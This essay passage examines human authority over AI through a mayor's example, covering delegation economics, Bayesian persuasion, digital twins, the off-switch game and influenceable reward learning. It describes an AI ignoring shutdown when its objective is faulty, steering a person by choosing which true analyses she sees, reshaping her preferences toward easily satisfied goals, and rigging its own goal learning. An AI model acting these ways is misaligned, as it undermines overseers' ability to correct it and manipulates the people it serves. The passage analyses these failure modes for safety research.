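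This information could help the AI serve Helen better, because it would have more of the background it needs to follow short instructions. But Jiang argues that a state a computer can read is not yet something the person has said. Helen still has to select it, recognise it as hers and authorise it, and she can do so only as fast as she can think. So a link a thousand times faster might greatly increase how much the AI knows about her but barely increase how much she decides. An AI that knew her well enough might also start to act on goals it predicted she would have, which is a different problem from obeying the goals she states.

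### What "make my town healthier" leaves open

Suppose Mayor Helen tells an AI, "make my town healthier". The instruction is 22 characters long, including spaces, so at roughly one bit per character it carries about 22 bits. The AI must make many decisions she hasn't mentioned, and plenty of them are about values.

The AI needs a definition of health. Longer lives and less chronic pain are both improvements, and the town can't afford to do everything possible about both. The AI also has to decide whose health counts for how much. Suppose the budget covers only one of two programmes. A blood-pressure scheme across the town would give 1,000 people an average of five extra weeks of life each, about 96 years in total. Better housing on the poorest estate would give 100 people an average of eight extra months each, about 67 years in total. The first programme produces more health overall, while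 the second gives more to people in worse health. Even with perfect forecasts for both programmes, the AI would still need to know whether Helen cared more about the total gain or about helping the least healthy.

Timing raises a similar problem, since nursery meals might do the most good in forty years and a new ambulance would do some good tonight. Freedom does too, because the town could tax alcohol, if the law allowed it, restrict the hours when shops sell it, or run advertisements and let people decide for themselves. People also want things from a town besides health. Closing the high street to cars would clean the air but might ruin the furniture shop. If the AI worked only from the town's average health, it could raise that average by attracting healthy young people and making life difficult for the sick until they moved away.

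An obedient AI could ask Helen. Twenty yes-or-no questions would distinguish about a million versions of the plan. In principle she could answer them all in a few seconds, but she would probably get stuck on the second question, because she has never had to decide how many extra weeks for one group are worth a month for another. To answer sensibly, she would need to think, argue with people and look at what each answer would lead to. The AI would also choose the questions, and so decide which matters she never considers.

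This is the main weakness in Musk's argument about bandwidth. The mayor is slow because she has not yet worked out what she wants in this much detail, so even an implant that could transmit a megabit per second would have very few of her views to send.

### Formal and real authority

Economists studied a similar division of labour long before people could delegate to AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it, and a country's president has real control over only a few of the government's decisions.

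Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a manager. They can carry out one project or none. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would be disastrous, so neither party would pick one blindly. Both can investigate. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project would bring, and the agent has probability *e*. The agent then makes a recommendation and the principal decides.

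If the principal has learned the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent has learned them, he recommends his own favourite. She could refuse, but Aghion and Tirole assume that his favourite is worth something to her too, so she does better to accept it than to do nothing or guess. The agent's proposal therefore prevails whenever he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

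Suppose Helen is the principal and has the formal right to decide in every case. She understands the options 5 per cent of the time, and her AI understands them 95 per cent of the time. Its proposal prevails when the AI understands the options and Helen doesn't, which happens in about 90 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.95). Helen chooses for herself in 5 per cent, and in the remaining 5 per cent or so neither understands the options and nothing happens.

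She isn't being lazy or foolish. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

If α is 0.8, this comes to 0.05*B* + 0.722*B*, or about 0.77*B*. If she approved only what she understood, she would get 0.05*B*. Even if α were 0.3, she would get more than six times as much by signing what the AI put in front of her.

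The agent in the model has interests of his own, such as an easier job or a better career. An obedient AI might have none, but it could still prefer a different plan from the one Helen would choose, because it had filled in the gaps in her instruction differently from how she would have. If it preferred the blood-pressure scheme and she would have preferred the housing, α would be less than 1 even though the AI was obedient.

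The model also helps explain why Helen might check less as the AI improved. Each extra percentage point of *E* is worth one per cent of (1 − α*e*)*B* to her, since knowing the facts helps only where the AI would not have served her well anyway. With α at 0.8, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts (1 − α*e*) from 0.6 to 0.24. A busy mayor would sensibly spend her time elsewhere, and her real authority would shrink further. In a firm, checking less has some benefit, because an agent who expects to be overruled less often works harder at finding good projects. An AI presumably doesn't get discouraged when someone overrules it, so checking more would take Helen's time but wouldn't reduce the AI's initiative.

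Formal authority can still give an ignorant principal some control. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the tempting projects would harm her. If the agent can prove which project is harmful, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled it out. Helen could likewise refuse to sign a plan until the AI proved that it wouldn't close the maternity ward, but she would have to be able to name that danger and check the proof.

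It also helps if the AI tells Helen what she needs to know. An agent in the model who could help the principal investigate may prefer to keep quiet, because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. He gains by speaking up only if her favourite project would give him more than a share *e* of his best outcome. With *e* at 95 per cent, she would have to want almost exactly what he wants. So to be obedient, Helen's AI would have to carry out her instructions and also volunteer information that could lead her to reject its plan.

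### How true information can steer a decision

An adviser who never lies can still greatly influence a decision by choosing what to investigate. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in "Bayesian Persuasion" (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor only wants convictions. The prosecutor chooses the kind of investigation but must report the result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and draws the correct conclusion from the result.

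Before hearing any evidence, the judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts only if she thinks the chance is at least 50 per cent. With no investigation, she would acquit all of 100 such defendants, including the 30 who are guilty. After a perfect investigation, she would convict exactly those 30.

The prosecutor can do better for himself than either. He needs a test that points to every guilty defendant and to as many innocent ones as the judge will tolerate. She will convict the people it points to as long as at least half of them are guilty. There are 30 guilty defendants, so the test can also point to 30 of the 70 innocent ones, or three in seven. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of guilt after a positive result, the judge's belief becomes:

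0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for her to convict. The outcome for 100 defendants is:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Acquitted | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The judge now convicts 60 of every 100 defendants. She is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, so she is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as she would have been with no evidence at all. Nobody has lied to her, and she has made no mistake in reasoning. A blood-group test can work in roughly this way. If the police find blood of a common group at the scene, the test will match the guilty person and also many innocent people, so a prosecutor who wanted convictions might prefer it to a DNA test.

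An AI could end up in the prosecutor's position without scheming. It can run thousands of analyses of Helen's town, but she has time to look at perhaps five, so something has to determine which five. If its training rewarded it for getting plans approved, it would tend to show her the analyses that lead to approval. Telling it to be truthful would not correct this, because all five analyses could be true.

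The example depends on some strong assumptions. The prosecutor has to commit to a test in advance, because the judge would trust him less if he could quietly drop unfavourable results. The judge also reasons perfectly, whereas people in experiments often don't, and AI can already change people's minds in conversation. The prosecutor's advantage shrinks if the judge demands more certainty. If she convicted only when she was 90 per cent sure, at most 33 of the 100 defendants could be convicted, and 30 of them would be guilty. Helen could protect herself similarly by insisting on much stronger evidence for plans that would be hard to undo, provided she still did so when busy.

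### Voters, patients and boards

The obvious reply is that people who know less already govern people who know more. Voters can't follow the arguments about interest rates, patients can't read their own scans, and many company directors couldn't do the jobs of the people they supervise. They depend heavily on experts, yet voters remove governments, patients refuse operations and boards dismiss chief executives. If their authority is worth something despite their ignorance, Helen's may be too.

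The reply is a good one, but these people have help, including from rival experts. A patient can ask for a second opinion, and the defendants in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example would be much better off with a lawyer who could order a further test. The lawyer would want to test the 60 people the first result pointed to, and a good test would clear the 30 who were innocent. For Helen, the rival could be an AI from another developer that checks the first AI's work.

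Audits can also uncover problems that no individual client could see. In the early 1990s, parents at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England consented to heart operations on their babies without knowing how the hospital compared with others. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, became worried about the number of deaths and began collecting figures. A public inquiry under Ian Kennedy concluded in 2001 that between 30 and 35 more babies had died there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. The parents had the formal right to refuse surgery, but they needed comparisons with other hospitals to know that they had a reason to.

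An auditor who depends on the people they audit is much less useful. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for providing it with other services. Although Enron's board had an audit committee and expert advice, the company went bankrupt the next year after hiding enormous debts.

Voters and patients can also judge many results without understanding how the experts produced them. A patient knows whether her knee still hurts, and voters know whether they can find work. This works best when results appear quickly and someone can still change course. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop him later but loses something by doing so. She will step in only if the damage is greater than that loss, so her control depends on keeping the loss small.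 They also note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it.

Finally, experts often want much the same thing as the people they serve. Surgeons, for example, want their patients to survive, out of decency and because deaths can damage their careers. In the model, α is already high before anyone checks the experts' work.

Most of these protections could apply to an ordinary AI that works for Helen from outside, though somebody would have to build and pay for them. A merged mind would make several of them harder to use. If Helen experienced the AI's conclusions as her own, as Musk expects, she would be less likely to seek a second opinion on them than on somebody else's advice. An auditor could inspect the AI's records, but part of the reasoning would have happened in Helen's brain, which she might reasonably refuse to let a stranger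 examine. If the AI also supplied much of what she saw and remembered, she might not be able to judge the results independently.

Helen and her AI might have closer interests than a patient and a surgeon do, at least if the AI ran entirely on her implant and stopped running when she died. People outside the merger could also still act, whatever her AI had persuaded her of. Her friends could tell her that she had changed, and the town's voters could remove her at the next election. So the merged mind as a whole could answer to others much as a mayor does now, even if its human part had little control over the rest.

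Helen would find dismissing the AI hardest. A patient can change doctors in an afternoon, but a person who had relied on an AI layer for twenty years might lose much of her memory and most of her skills with it. In 2019, Musk took hope from people's attachment to both their limbic system and their cortex. The same attachment to an AI layer would be part of the problem, because a person who could not imagine life without the AI would be in a poor position to govern it.

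## What remains of goal-setting when the AI can predict the goal

A mayor who signs plans she hasn't fully understood has at least told her AI what she wants. If the AI could predict that too, it could start work before she said anything. That would resolve Musk's worry about slow human speech, but it would also remove much of the role he gives humans, which is to supply goals. How close this is depends on how well an AI can model a particular person, which researchers have begun to measure.

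### Building a model of one person

A common method is to give a language model a long record of a person's own words and tell it to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a sociologists' script that covered the person's life story and adding its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. For every prediction, the researchers gave the model the whole transcript and told it to imitate the interviewee.

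The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and did so again two weeks later. People are not fully consistent, and on average they repeated their earlier answer 81.25 per cent of the time. The simulations matched the first set of answers 68.85 per cent of the time, which gives:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The simulations reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did. But much of that score doesn't depend on knowing the individual, since simulations based only on age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 per cent on the same measure.

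In a revised version from November 2026, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added a baseline of guessing the most common answer to each question, which was right 59.3 per cent of the time. Simulations that had both the interview and the person's other survey answers were right 72.8 per cent of the time, and people's own consistency was 79.5 per cent. The simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency. With the interview alone, the newer model scored 69.4 per cent, hardly more than in 2024, though the researchers had removed some questions in between. More information about the person seems to have helped more than a better model did. Several of the researchers have founded or hold shares in companies that simulate people, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

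### Digital twins and the average answer

Researchers and companies often call such models digital twins. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing misinformation to hiring algorithms, and compared each person's answers with the twin's. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, measured as a share of the scale. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

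| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers gave the twins no statistically significant gain in accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.2. Earlier results for these twins looked much better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 71.7 per cent, about 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

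*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a twin can score well while capturing little of the person. Suppose people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average, and Helen rates it at 75. A model that answers 60 for everybody will be only 15 points out for her, and will look fairly accurate overall. In all four datasets Ahn and colleagues examined, giving the average answer beat the language model.

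They then looked at how far each person differed from the average. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate lasting differences from noise. About 61 per cent of the variation was lasting, and the language model's predictions accounted for about 5 per cent. Most of the lasting variation concerned particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. Training two models further on human answers made them worse at recovering it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that, on personality questionnaires, many models stay close to guesses about the whole population.

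The revised results from Park and colleagues are better than this criticism suggests, since their simulations clearly beat guessing the most common answer. The simulations also agreed with the real person more often (73 per cent) than with a simulation that had no personal information (64 per cent). The kind of question may be part of the explanation. Ahn and colleagues found that models recovered far more about people's support for policies than about most other things. An AI that knows Helen's politics can probably guess her view of a new tax, but it may have little basis for predicting whether she would enjoy a pottery class.

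### From answers to decisions

Predicting what people will do is harder, even for small decisions. Participants in the Park study also played five games in which they could share real money or keep it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were wrong by 0.29 on average. Assuming that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players tended to maximise their earnings more than the real ones, and adding people's interviews and survey answers to basic demographic facts did not correct this.

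*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Each entry received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted parents who had a child with the share of actual parents the model identified. The best model that used survey data scored 0.76. When it predicted a child, it was right 91 per cent of the time, but it missed a third of the people who had one. Models trained on government records of about four million people reached only 0.59, although births were rarer in that group, which lowers the score. A large language model and another advanced system did no better than older methods.

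A simple model that used only people's statements about whether and when they intended to have a child scored 0.64. When Sivak and colleagues removed those statements from two of the strongest survey models, performance fell substantially, and nothing else in the data made up for the loss. Asking people was still, in large part, the most practical way to find out whether they were going to have a child.

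Some of what remained was probably unpredictable from any such data. Whether a couple trying for a baby conceives in a given month is partly chance, and contraception sometimes fails. The researchers simulated this chance and estimated that even an ideal survey model would score between 0.86 and 0.94.

Over longer periods, prediction can be very poor. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data on American children up to the age of nine to predict 484 outcomes at fifteen. The median R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average, was 0.03. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, at 0.62. Many of the outcomes, including height, weren't choices, and the study used standard machine learning methods, so the result is only indirect evidence about how well an AI could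 predict decisions.

An AI that had read Helen's messages for twenty years, or received signals from her brain, would have far more information than any of these models had, so these findings are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. They do show that present systems predict people less well than their headline scores suggest. If a future system could predict Helen's wishes 99 per cent of the time, the harder problem would be deciding what it should do with the prediction.

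### Assistance games

One answer comes from assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016 in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". In these games, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with a probability for each goal the person might have. When the person acts, the machine raises the probability of the goals that would make that action likely and lowers the others. It then chooses the action with the best expected result for the person, given the updated probabilities.

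Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Helen wants to give up meat. It expects her to order a meatless dish 80 per cent of the time if she does, and 30 per cent of the time if she doesn't. When she orders lentil soup, the probability that she wants to give up meat becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The AI doesn't need a complete statement of her goals, which she couldn't write anyway, but it does need a theory of how her goals produce her behaviour. If it assumed that she always orders what she values most, it would infer from a single lasagne order that she didn't care about farm animals, when she had ordered it because she was tired and hungry.

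### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same approach to examine when a machine would let a person stop it. The machine can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0. The machine's objective is to get the best result for the person, but it is uncertain whether the action would be good for her.

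Say the action is worth +10 to Helen with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the AI acts alone, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it waits, and Helen allows the action only when it is good for her, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Consulting Helen gains 4, because she prevents the bad outcome. Now suppose the AI has learned a lot about her and the probability is 0.99. Acting alone is worth 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8, and waiting to consult her is worth 9.9, a gain of only 0.1. The AI therefore has less reason to ask Helen as its model of her improves.

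In this game, asking carries no penalty, so even a gain of 0.1 makes it worthwhile. In real life, a question interrupts Helen and delays whatever the AI was about to do. If that is equivalent to losing half a point, the AI should stop asking once it is more than 95 per cent sure. If talking to people would be like talking to a tree, as Musk remarked, the penalty for each question would be larger, because the AI would wait longer for an answer relative to its own speed.

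Helen can also be wrong about what is good for her. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth 10 × (*p* − ε), where *p* is the probability that the action is good. Acting alone is worth 10 × (2*p* − 1), so the gain from asking is:

10 × (1 − *p* − ε)

With *p* at 0.99 and Helen wrong 2 per cent of the time, asking her loses 0.1. On these assumptions, the AI should consult her only if she is less likely to be mistaken than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. In their model, people err mainly when little is at stake, but the same trade-off appears. A superintelligence might have the same reason not to let any adult switch it off.

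They give one reason to keep the switch even when the AI's model of the person's goals is exact, which is that she may know a fact the AI lacks. For example, Helen might have heard this morning that her friend is in hospital, so a train to his flat would be useless. That reason also weakens as the AI learns more about the world.

The AI in this game defers to Helen because her decision is evidence about what is good for her. The game gives her no right to decide, unlike the law that lets her refuse an operation, so she influences the AI only while it can learn something new from her answers.

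### When the machine's model is wrong

All these calculations assume that the AI's probabilities are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong in the AI, and that the same fault may stop the AI from obeying a shutdown command.

In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's values. The machine is unsure of those values and considers both equally likely, but the person can advise it. There is a 10 per cent chance, however, that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the machine counts the −50 outcome as +54. It then rates both possible outcomes of the risky action above the safe one, and takes the risk whatever the person says. This ends in disaster 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points, which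 is more than the person could gain even if everything else went perfectly.

Adding an off switch that the machine can choose to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that being switched off is worth 0 and continuing is worth more. Its calculation allows for uncertainty about the person's values but not about the faulty formula it uses to weigh them, so no amount of protest will correct it. Carey shows that a hard-coded switch, which works whatever the machine calculates, would make the game worth playing again, with an expected value of 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid situations in which someone could press the switch. He recommends relying on one small part that engineers can check thoroughly, since nobody is likely to get a complete model of human values exactly right.

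The research on digital twins suggests how such a fault could arise without a programming error. A model that predicts what most people want can be accurate on average but badly wrong about an unusual person. If it estimates a 0.99 chance that an action suits Helen when the true chance is 0.6, it will value her opinion at 0.1 instead of 4. It might also learn to treat her objections as a sign of tiredness, in which case they would not lower its confidence.

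Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that sometimes overrides mistaken orders can serve people better than one that always obeys, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether this feature of assistance games is a strength or a bug. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that a machine performs badly when it is too uncertain about the goal, so making it permanently less certain is not an easy fix. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks safety rules, including rules about shutdown, above the machine's task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them. The machine would then accept being switched off even if it was sure the person was making a mistake. This comes much closer to giving the person authority, though somebody still has to build the ranking correctly.

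### Whether a prediction can replace a decision

If Helen's AI correctly estimates a 99 per cent chance that she will want to visit her ill friend on Saturday, it could find a train, prepare the booking and wait for her to agree. The prediction would then save her time without taking away any of her authority.

The AI could instead buy the ticket, tell her, and cancel if she objects. Her authority would then depend on whether she notices and whether cancelling puts things back as they were. A refundable ticket is fairly harmless. But if the AI has also told her friend to expect her, it has changed her choice, because staying at home would now disappoint him. Her silence would also be poor evidence that she agreed, since status quo bias might keep her from objecting.

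Or the AI could arrange her Saturday, and everything else, without consulting her. If it made a hundred decisions a day and was right about 99 per cent of them, it would get about one wrong every day, and she would have no regular way to correct the mistake. Even if it made no mistakes, her part in setting the goals would have ended when it collected its data.

One defence of prediction is that a predictable choice is still a choice. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume was certain that an honest and wealthy friend who came to his house would not stab him to steal his silver inkstand. Hume's certainty did not make the friend any less free. Helen's friends could likewise have predicted that she would make the journey, and it would still have been her decision to go.

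This seems right, but it applies only when Helen makes a decision. Being predictable doesn't make her decision any less hers, but once the AI stops consulting her, she no longer makes one. To justify that arrangement, someone would have to argue that all that matters is getting what she would have chosen.

Medicine comes close to that view when a patient is unconscious. Doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 studies and found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68 per cent of the time. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a language model trained on a patient's own writing might do better. If it did, using it could well be an improvement, but it would be replacing a decision the patient couldn't make. The doctors would still have to ask her when she woke up.

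Making a decision can also have an effect that predicting it can't. A man who is 99 per cent sure that his partner will marry him still has to propose, because they aren't engaged until she says yes. Votes work in much the same way, and some people think opinion polls do too. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but says that a core point of polling is to ask real people.

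A deeper objection is that people partly form their goals by choosing. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in "Hard Choices" (2017) that when the reasons don't settle which of two options is better, a person can commit to one and so give herself a new reason for it. Suppose Helen is torn between staying at the hospital and retraining as a doctor. If Chang is right, there may be no fact yet about which life she wants. An AI that knew her well might still predict her choice, but that is different from discovering a goal she already has.

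Psychologists have tested on a small scale whether choosing shapes what people want. Jack Brehm reported in 1956 that women who had chosen between two household appliances afterwards rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that such results could arise even if preferences stayed the same, because the choice reveals a preference that the first rating measured imperfectly. In the same year, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem by having people choose between holiday destinations without seeing which was which. People still rated the destination they had picked more highly afterwards, but not when a computer had chosen for them. Rating holidays is very different from choosing a career, so this is only modest support for the idea.

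If it does, an AI that skipped Helen's choices would tend to keep acting on her old preferences. If it had begun ordering her meals before she read about farming, it would have learned that she liked lasagne and kept ordering it. She might never have sat in a restaurant, faced a menu that conflicted with her new beliefs, and had to decide what to do. The AI would also gradually stop getting evidence that its model was out of date, because more and more of the meals in its records would be ones it had ordered itself. This could happen even if it had no incentive to make her more predictable.

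A more capable AI could also try to predict how Helen would change. It might simulate her reading the book, arguing with a colleague and giving up meat, and then start serving her lentils. But the real Helen would have done none of this, and she would probably still expect lasagne. The simulation would also depend on which books and colleagues the AI included. If different conversations would have led her to different conclusions, the AI would have to choose which conclusion to act on, and she would have no say in the choice.

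Helen still does not have to make every decision herself. She could reasonably leave train times and toothpaste to the AI, and handing over a decision is also a choice, as long as she can take it back. The argument applies mainly to choices that help form her aims, such as her work, her friendships and what she is willing to eat. The AI would keep needing her for these choices, because her later goals would depend on decisions she had not yet made.

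If choosing forms people's goals, an AI should follow a different rule from the one in the off-switch game. Under that game's rule, it would consult a person where it was least certain what she wanted, for instance about which of two new soups she would prefer. Under the different rule, it could pick the soup and apologise if she disliked it, but it should ask her about retraining as a doctor even when it was almost sure what she would say.

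## How an AI that serves goals can come to change them, and what would prevent it

An AI that asks Helen about every important choice may still influence her answers. This can happen if its makers reward it for satisfying her and some of the goals she could have are easier to satisfy than others, even if the AI has no ill will toward her and no secret plans.

Suppose Helen takes ten days off work to write a novel, and her AI tries to make her total satisfaction over those days as high as possible. Writing is hard and some of her chapters are bad, so even with the AI's help she rates each day at 4 points. The AI could instead spend the first two days interrupting her with short videos, chosen to give her a taste for them. She gets little writing done and rates those days at 1 point each. By the third day she would rather watch videos than write. Videos are easy to supply, so she rates each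 of the remaining eight days at 9 points. The totals are:

Helping with the novel: 10 × 4 = 40

Shifting her taste to videos: 2 × 1 + 8 × 9 = 74

The AI picks the videos because that is what its makers rewarded, and Helen is sincere when she gives a day 9 points. But on the first day she wanted to write a novel and placed no value on videos. By that standard, the video plan earns 2 points, all from the little writing she did at the start.

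Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar argument about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). Software that chooses what people see can get more clicks by learning what they like, but also by making them more predictable.

### Which version of a person keeps the score

Most methods of training an AI to follow people's wishes assume that those wishes stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what happens without that assumption. They started with the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that learns from reward. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, a probability for each result an action might have, and one reward function that scores the results. They added the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers anything that affects the person's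 judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can now change the person as well as the situation *s*. The probability that it leads to a new situation s′ and a new state of the person θ′ is:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each state of the person also has its own reward function, so Helen can score the same day differently before and after the videos. This makes the reward influenceable, meaning the AI's actions can change how its success is measured.

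The model doesn't say which version of Helen should keep the score. Three obvious choices give these results:

| Who scores each day | State used on day *t* | Novel plan | Video plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen as she was at the start | θ₀ | 40 | 2 |
| Helen as she is on that day | θₜ | 40 | 74 |
| Helen as she is at the end | θ₁₀ | 40 | 90 |

The 90 assumes that Helen, once she loves videos, looks back on the first two days and gives them 9 points as well.

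Scoring by current preferences fails for Helen because the AI gets credit for satisfying a taste that it created. The method sounds fair because the person living through a day seems best placed to judge it. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems in effect use this method when they learn to collect as many clicks as possible over time.

People often judge things better in hindsight, which is an advantage of relying on their final preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare this approach to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. But relying on final preferences gives the AI even more freedom to influence Helen, because her objections before the change no longer count. The AI could do almost anything to her as long as she ended up approving.

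If the AI judges outcomes by her initial preferences, it helps with the novel. But it would also hold her to those preferences if she later had good reason to abandon them. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient valued at the first session might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Judging by initial preferences can even lead the AI to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that judged outcomes by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

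Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, because no plan is best according to every version of the person. They also point out that it may be impossible to tell from the mathematics which version to trust. Suppose Helen starts her holiday liking short videos, and the AI spends two tedious days getting her interested in writing, which she then loves. The numbers could be the same, but many people would now call the AI a good teacher.

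Limiting how far ahead the AI plans would avoid the problem in this example only if the limit were short enough. Over *H* days, the novel plan earns 4*H* and the video plan earns 2 + 9(*H* − 2). An AI that counted only the next three days would help Helen write, because the novel plan leads by 12 points to 11. One that counted four days would choose the video plan, which leads by 20 to 16. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one possible, irreversible change in a person. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI that scores by current preferences will have an incentive to cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

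However, planning less far ahead can also make some kinds of influence more attractive. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later loses readers' trust, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will choose it when one that plans further ahead would not. Carroll and colleagues found no planning period that was guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Learning a goal that the learner can alter

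A more cautious AI would treat Helen's goal as unknown and learn about it from her, as in the assistance games. But this can also go wrong if the AI acts on the goal while still learning it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is easier to achieve, so it is worth 10 points and medicine is worth 1. If the child wants as many points as possible and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother.

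The child has chosen a goal while appearing to learn one. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's choice of actions changes the goal it should expect, on average, to end up with. They call it influenceable if the learner's actions do anything more than reveal facts that settle the goal independently. In an uninfluenceable process, the probability of a reward function R after a history *h* is:

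P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over possible worlds, each written μ (mu). The world determines the goal, and the learner's experience affects only its beliefs about which world it is in. The same would be true of the child if both parents always agreed, because asking either would reveal the same answer.

Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes can't be rigged. Suppose a child chooses one parent to ask about a career and adopts the answer as a goal. If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the child can't rig the process, because the odds of "banker" are the same whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents would give different answers, the goal depends on which one the child asks.

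Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show how badly this can turn out. A coin toss decides whether an AI will play white or black, and the AI earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its side loses. Either way, it has an equal chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" or "black wins". But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI reverses the rule.

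A riggable process can make an AI act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because that leaves 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point for asking the father. The AI may also avoid learning its goal. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simple program that moved around a grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Both parents would have said "doctor", and the program already had this information. But its rules counted each career as equally likely to be right until it asked, so it avoided both parents and went straight to the money. This earned 4.9 points under its own rules, but lost 0.1 under the goal the parents would have given it.

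An envelope containing a goal can illustrate the proposed remedy. If someone tells an AI to pursue the goal that was in the envelope an hour ago, the AI can't change that goal. If they tell it to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, the AI can write the goal itself. The remedy is to tell it to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI could still put a note in the envelope, but the note would not be evidence of what that goal is.

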